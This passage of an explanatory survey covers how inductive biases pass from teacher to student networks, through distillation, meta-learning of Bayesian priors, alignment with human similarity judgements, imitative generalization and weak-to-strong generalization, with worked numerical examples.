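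The other test was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", where the noun nearest the verb is not its subject. The teacher was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and has to compress what it has read into a fixed-size memory. It was correct 97.7% of the time, while a transformer, which sees all the words at once, was correct 95.4% of the time. Distillation raised the transformer to 96.0%, about a quarter of the way to the LSTM. Distillation closed a larger share of the gap when the student's design was more like the teacher's. A transformer that could only look back at earlier words closed about 60% of its own gap, and one that also reused the same layer repeatedly, as an LSTM does, closed about 70%.

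In both tests, the student's internal representations also became more like the teacher's. But the student learned to solve one task and did not acquire the teacher's way of learning new ones.

### Practice tasks drawn from a prior

Researchers can change how a student learns new tasks by training it on many tasks that call for the same bias. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their prior covers rules built from a few basic operations and gives a higher probability to rules that use fewer operations.

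The student was an LSTM that predicted the next symbol in a string. In each round of practice, the researchers drew a language from the prior and trained a temporary copy of the student on some of its strings. They tested the copy on other strings from the same language and used its errors to improve the original student's starting weights θ. If the copy takes only one training step, of size α, the update is

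$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the copy's weights after training, and β is the step size for the original. The update therefore favours starting weights from which the student predicts well after a little training, even if it predicts badly before. This technique is called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

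McCoy and Griffiths then tested the student on 56 languages that had not appeared in practice. It learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that searches for rules explicitly, while the same network without practice needed roughly ten times as many. The student took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the Bayesian model took up to seven days.

That speed made it possible to train the student on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. With all the data, practice hardly affected the student's perplexity (19.67 with practice and 19.75 without), but with a small network and one thirty-second of the data, practice lowered it from 57.4 to 51.2. The practised student was also better at handling repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the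 room by the kitchen". This fits the prior, which includes an operation for repetition. The method worked less well with transformers.

### Whether the network acquires the prior

The practised student learns faster, but this doesn't prove that it has acquired the prior behind its practice tasks. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, created 5,000 languages and had some networks practise mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. If practice transferred the prior, the second group should have generalized worse, but both groups generalized about equally well.

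Practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000. One such language contains abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, and a network needs to count to learn it. Practice on languages with simpler rules brought little benefit. GRUs, a related type of network that can't form the necessary counters, gained nothing from practice. Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, that later training can easily reach. They inferred the counters from the networks' behaviour and did not look for them inside the networks.

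A prior should also keep a student from fitting chance patterns in its data, however long it trains. Starting weights do this only early in training. Suppose practice has set a student's single weight to 2, and the few examples of a new task happen to fit best at 6. If each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, the weight is 4.7 after five steps and practically 6 after fifty. A Bayesian student with a prior centred on 2 would settle between 2 and 6 and stay there.

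*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in McCoy and Griffiths's student. The original procedure stopped after 6 to 15 passes through small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on new strings gradually rose, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings.

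They also object to the original score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. The student had a perfect score after training on 1,000 strings from the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, the longest with 16 of each letter. It correctly predicted where a string ends for up to 38 of each letter, but failed on every longer string. Training on a hundred times as much data raised the limit only to 45. The student had clearly generalized, and strings beyond its limit are so rare in this language (about one in five million) that they hardly affect its average performance. But the Bayesian model had learned the rule, which has no limit. Practice therefore gave the student a much better start without making it generalize as the Bayesian model does.

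### Human judgements of similarity

Researchers can write down a prior for artificial languages, but not everything that determines how people group what they see. They can, however, ask people to do the grouping. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures.

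A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the product of two lists gives a similarity S. The probability that the model pairs pictures a and b, leaving c as the odd one out, is

$$P(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ab}}+e^{S_{ac}}+e^{S_{bc}}}$$

One standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants because of their colour, texture or background. If a lizard and a plant have a similarity of 3, and a dog has a similarity of 1 to each, the model assigns a 79% probability to the dog being the odd one out, whereas most people would pick the plant.

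The researchers first adjusted the representations of a large vision model so that these probabilities fitted the human answers and an estimate of how uncertain people were. This model became the teacher and labelled ten million sets of three photographs. The students then trained to match its probabilities. They had previously learned in different ways, such as by classifying images or writing captions.

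On sets of pictures from broadly different categories, the weakest student agreed with the majority of people 36.1% of the time before training, barely better than guessing, and 65.7% of the time afterward. Individual people agreed with one another less often, 61.9% of the time, because a majority answer is easier to predict than one person's.

The students also generalized better. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when they learned new categories from one labelled picture of each. All the students improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. They also came to organize images more similarly, so one teacher could move quite different students towards the same structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, because human judgement contains errors and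 contradictions.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, deliberately build a human distortion of probability into preference training. In experiments with gambles, people tend to overweight unlikely extreme outcomes, so a 20% chance of the best prize might count as 30%. The paper argues that people perceive a language model's possible answers in a similar way. Its method compares each token's probability with the one an earlier copy of the model gave it, limits the effect of extreme ratios between the two, and regularly updates the copy. In a test of following instructions, training on fresh answers had been 1.3 to 1.6 times better than training on existing ones, and the method closed that gap. The results support the method more than the explanation based on human bias, because most of the improvement came from updating the copy, and the method also helped with mathematics,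 where human perception of probability should hardly matter.

### Imitative generalization

A student fitted to human judgements still relies on its own inductive bias to generalize to new situations. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed imitative generalization, which would let people do the generalizing instead. It is meant for questions that people could answer only if they had learned from as much data as a model has.

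Imagine a collection of labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and a second, unlabelled collection in which some huskies stand on grass. A network might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find it more plausible that a husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Imitative generalization searches for a text z, containing instructions or background knowledge, that maximizes

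$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find z before they see the data D. The second measures how well people who have read z predict each label y from its photograph x. People then use the best text to label the second collection, and a network learns to imitate those labels.

People can't read every candidate text, so networks trained on samples of human judgements stand in for them during the search. When the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on these judgements. The networks therefore only imitate people on cases like those they trained on, while people do the generalizing to new cases, such as from snow to grass.

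Suppose people find the text about wolves 1,000 times as plausible as the one about white pixels. The wolf text then has a lead of 6.9 in the formula, which it can lose only if people predict the labels better with the other text. They might, because a dog's appearance is hard to describe in words. If readers give the correct label a probability of 90% with the wolf text and 95% with the other, the lead disappears after 128 photographs.

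The main difficulty is therefore how to represent z. It must be able to hold everything a network could learn from the data, and people must still be able to understand it. If z is text, some knowledge may be impossible to express in a reasonable length, and searching through long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow. z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. However, a part that detects snow would fit the training data just as well with the note "detects huskies", so people would have to notice from the network's structure that the note is wrong. Critics also doubt that people can judge the plausibility of a z that makes thousands of interacting claims. Proponents of imitative generalization describe it as a research proposal and not yet an algorithm.

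### Strong students with weak teachers

Copying the teacher's inductive bias helps only if that bias suits the task better than the student's own. In Abnar and colleagues' experiment, a CNN taught by an MLP classified 97.6% of shifted digits correctly, compared with 37.3% for MLPs trained without a teacher. The MLP's labels for ordinary digits were nearly all correct, and the CNN generalized from them using its own bias. It would have done far worse if it had also acquired the MLP's bias.

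A student can do better than a teacher whose labels are often wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small, GPT-2-level language model on correct answers to a task, then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher on various tasks. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) notes that GPT-4 was right even on hard problems where the small model had failed.

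Ordinary training still left GPT-4 far below what it could do with correct answers. An additional loss term that encouraged it to be confident in its own answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Researchers measure such results by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

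If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student would score 90% after training on correct answers, the PGR is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 in seven days, using a weak teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The agents raised it to 0.97 in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. Almost complete recovery on one chat dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

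### When disagreement is an improvement

Burns and colleagues found that students improved more on their teachers when they disagreed with them more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks with numerical answers. With d for the average squared difference, f_S for the student, f_T for the teacher and f* for the correct answers,

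$$d(f_S,f^*)\;\le\;d(f_T,f^*)-d(f_S,f_T)$$

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement, called the misfit. The proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answers and chooses, from all the functions it can represent, the one closest to the teacher's labels. This set must be convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. The line from the student to the teacher then makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from the student to the correct answers, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

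A small example shows the effect of the assumptions. A student sees only the inputs 1 and 2 and can only learn to multiply its input by a number θ. The table lists three possible situations, with the answers for the two inputs in brackets.

| Correct answers | Teacher's labels | Student's answers | Teacher's error | Student's error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | (4, 4) | (2.4, 4.8) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
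| (2, 4) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (2.4, 4.8) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the first row, the student can't reproduce the teacher's mistake, so most of the error disappears. In the second, the student can represent the teacher's systematic mistake and copies it exactly. In the third, the teacher is right but the student can't represent the correct answers, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

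The labels, the student's answers and the misfit are the same in the first and third rows, so no one can tell from these alone whether the difference between student and teacher has helped or done harm. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing, from several weak teachers, the one whose error minus the misfit is smallest. Engineers need some correct answers to measure the teacher's error.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. For sets that are not convex, the student combines several models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not require a convex set or a student that can represent the correct answers. Its formula contains a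 residual term instead, and the student is guaranteed to outperform the teacher only if that term is small enough.

All these results measure teacher and student against correct answers that don't depend on the teacher. If the task is to act on a person's preferences, the same behaviour can reflect a mistake or a preference, as with the graduate student who started a paper late. An assistant that insisted on an earlier start would disagree with that behaviour to the same extent whether it was correcting a mistake or overriding a preference.
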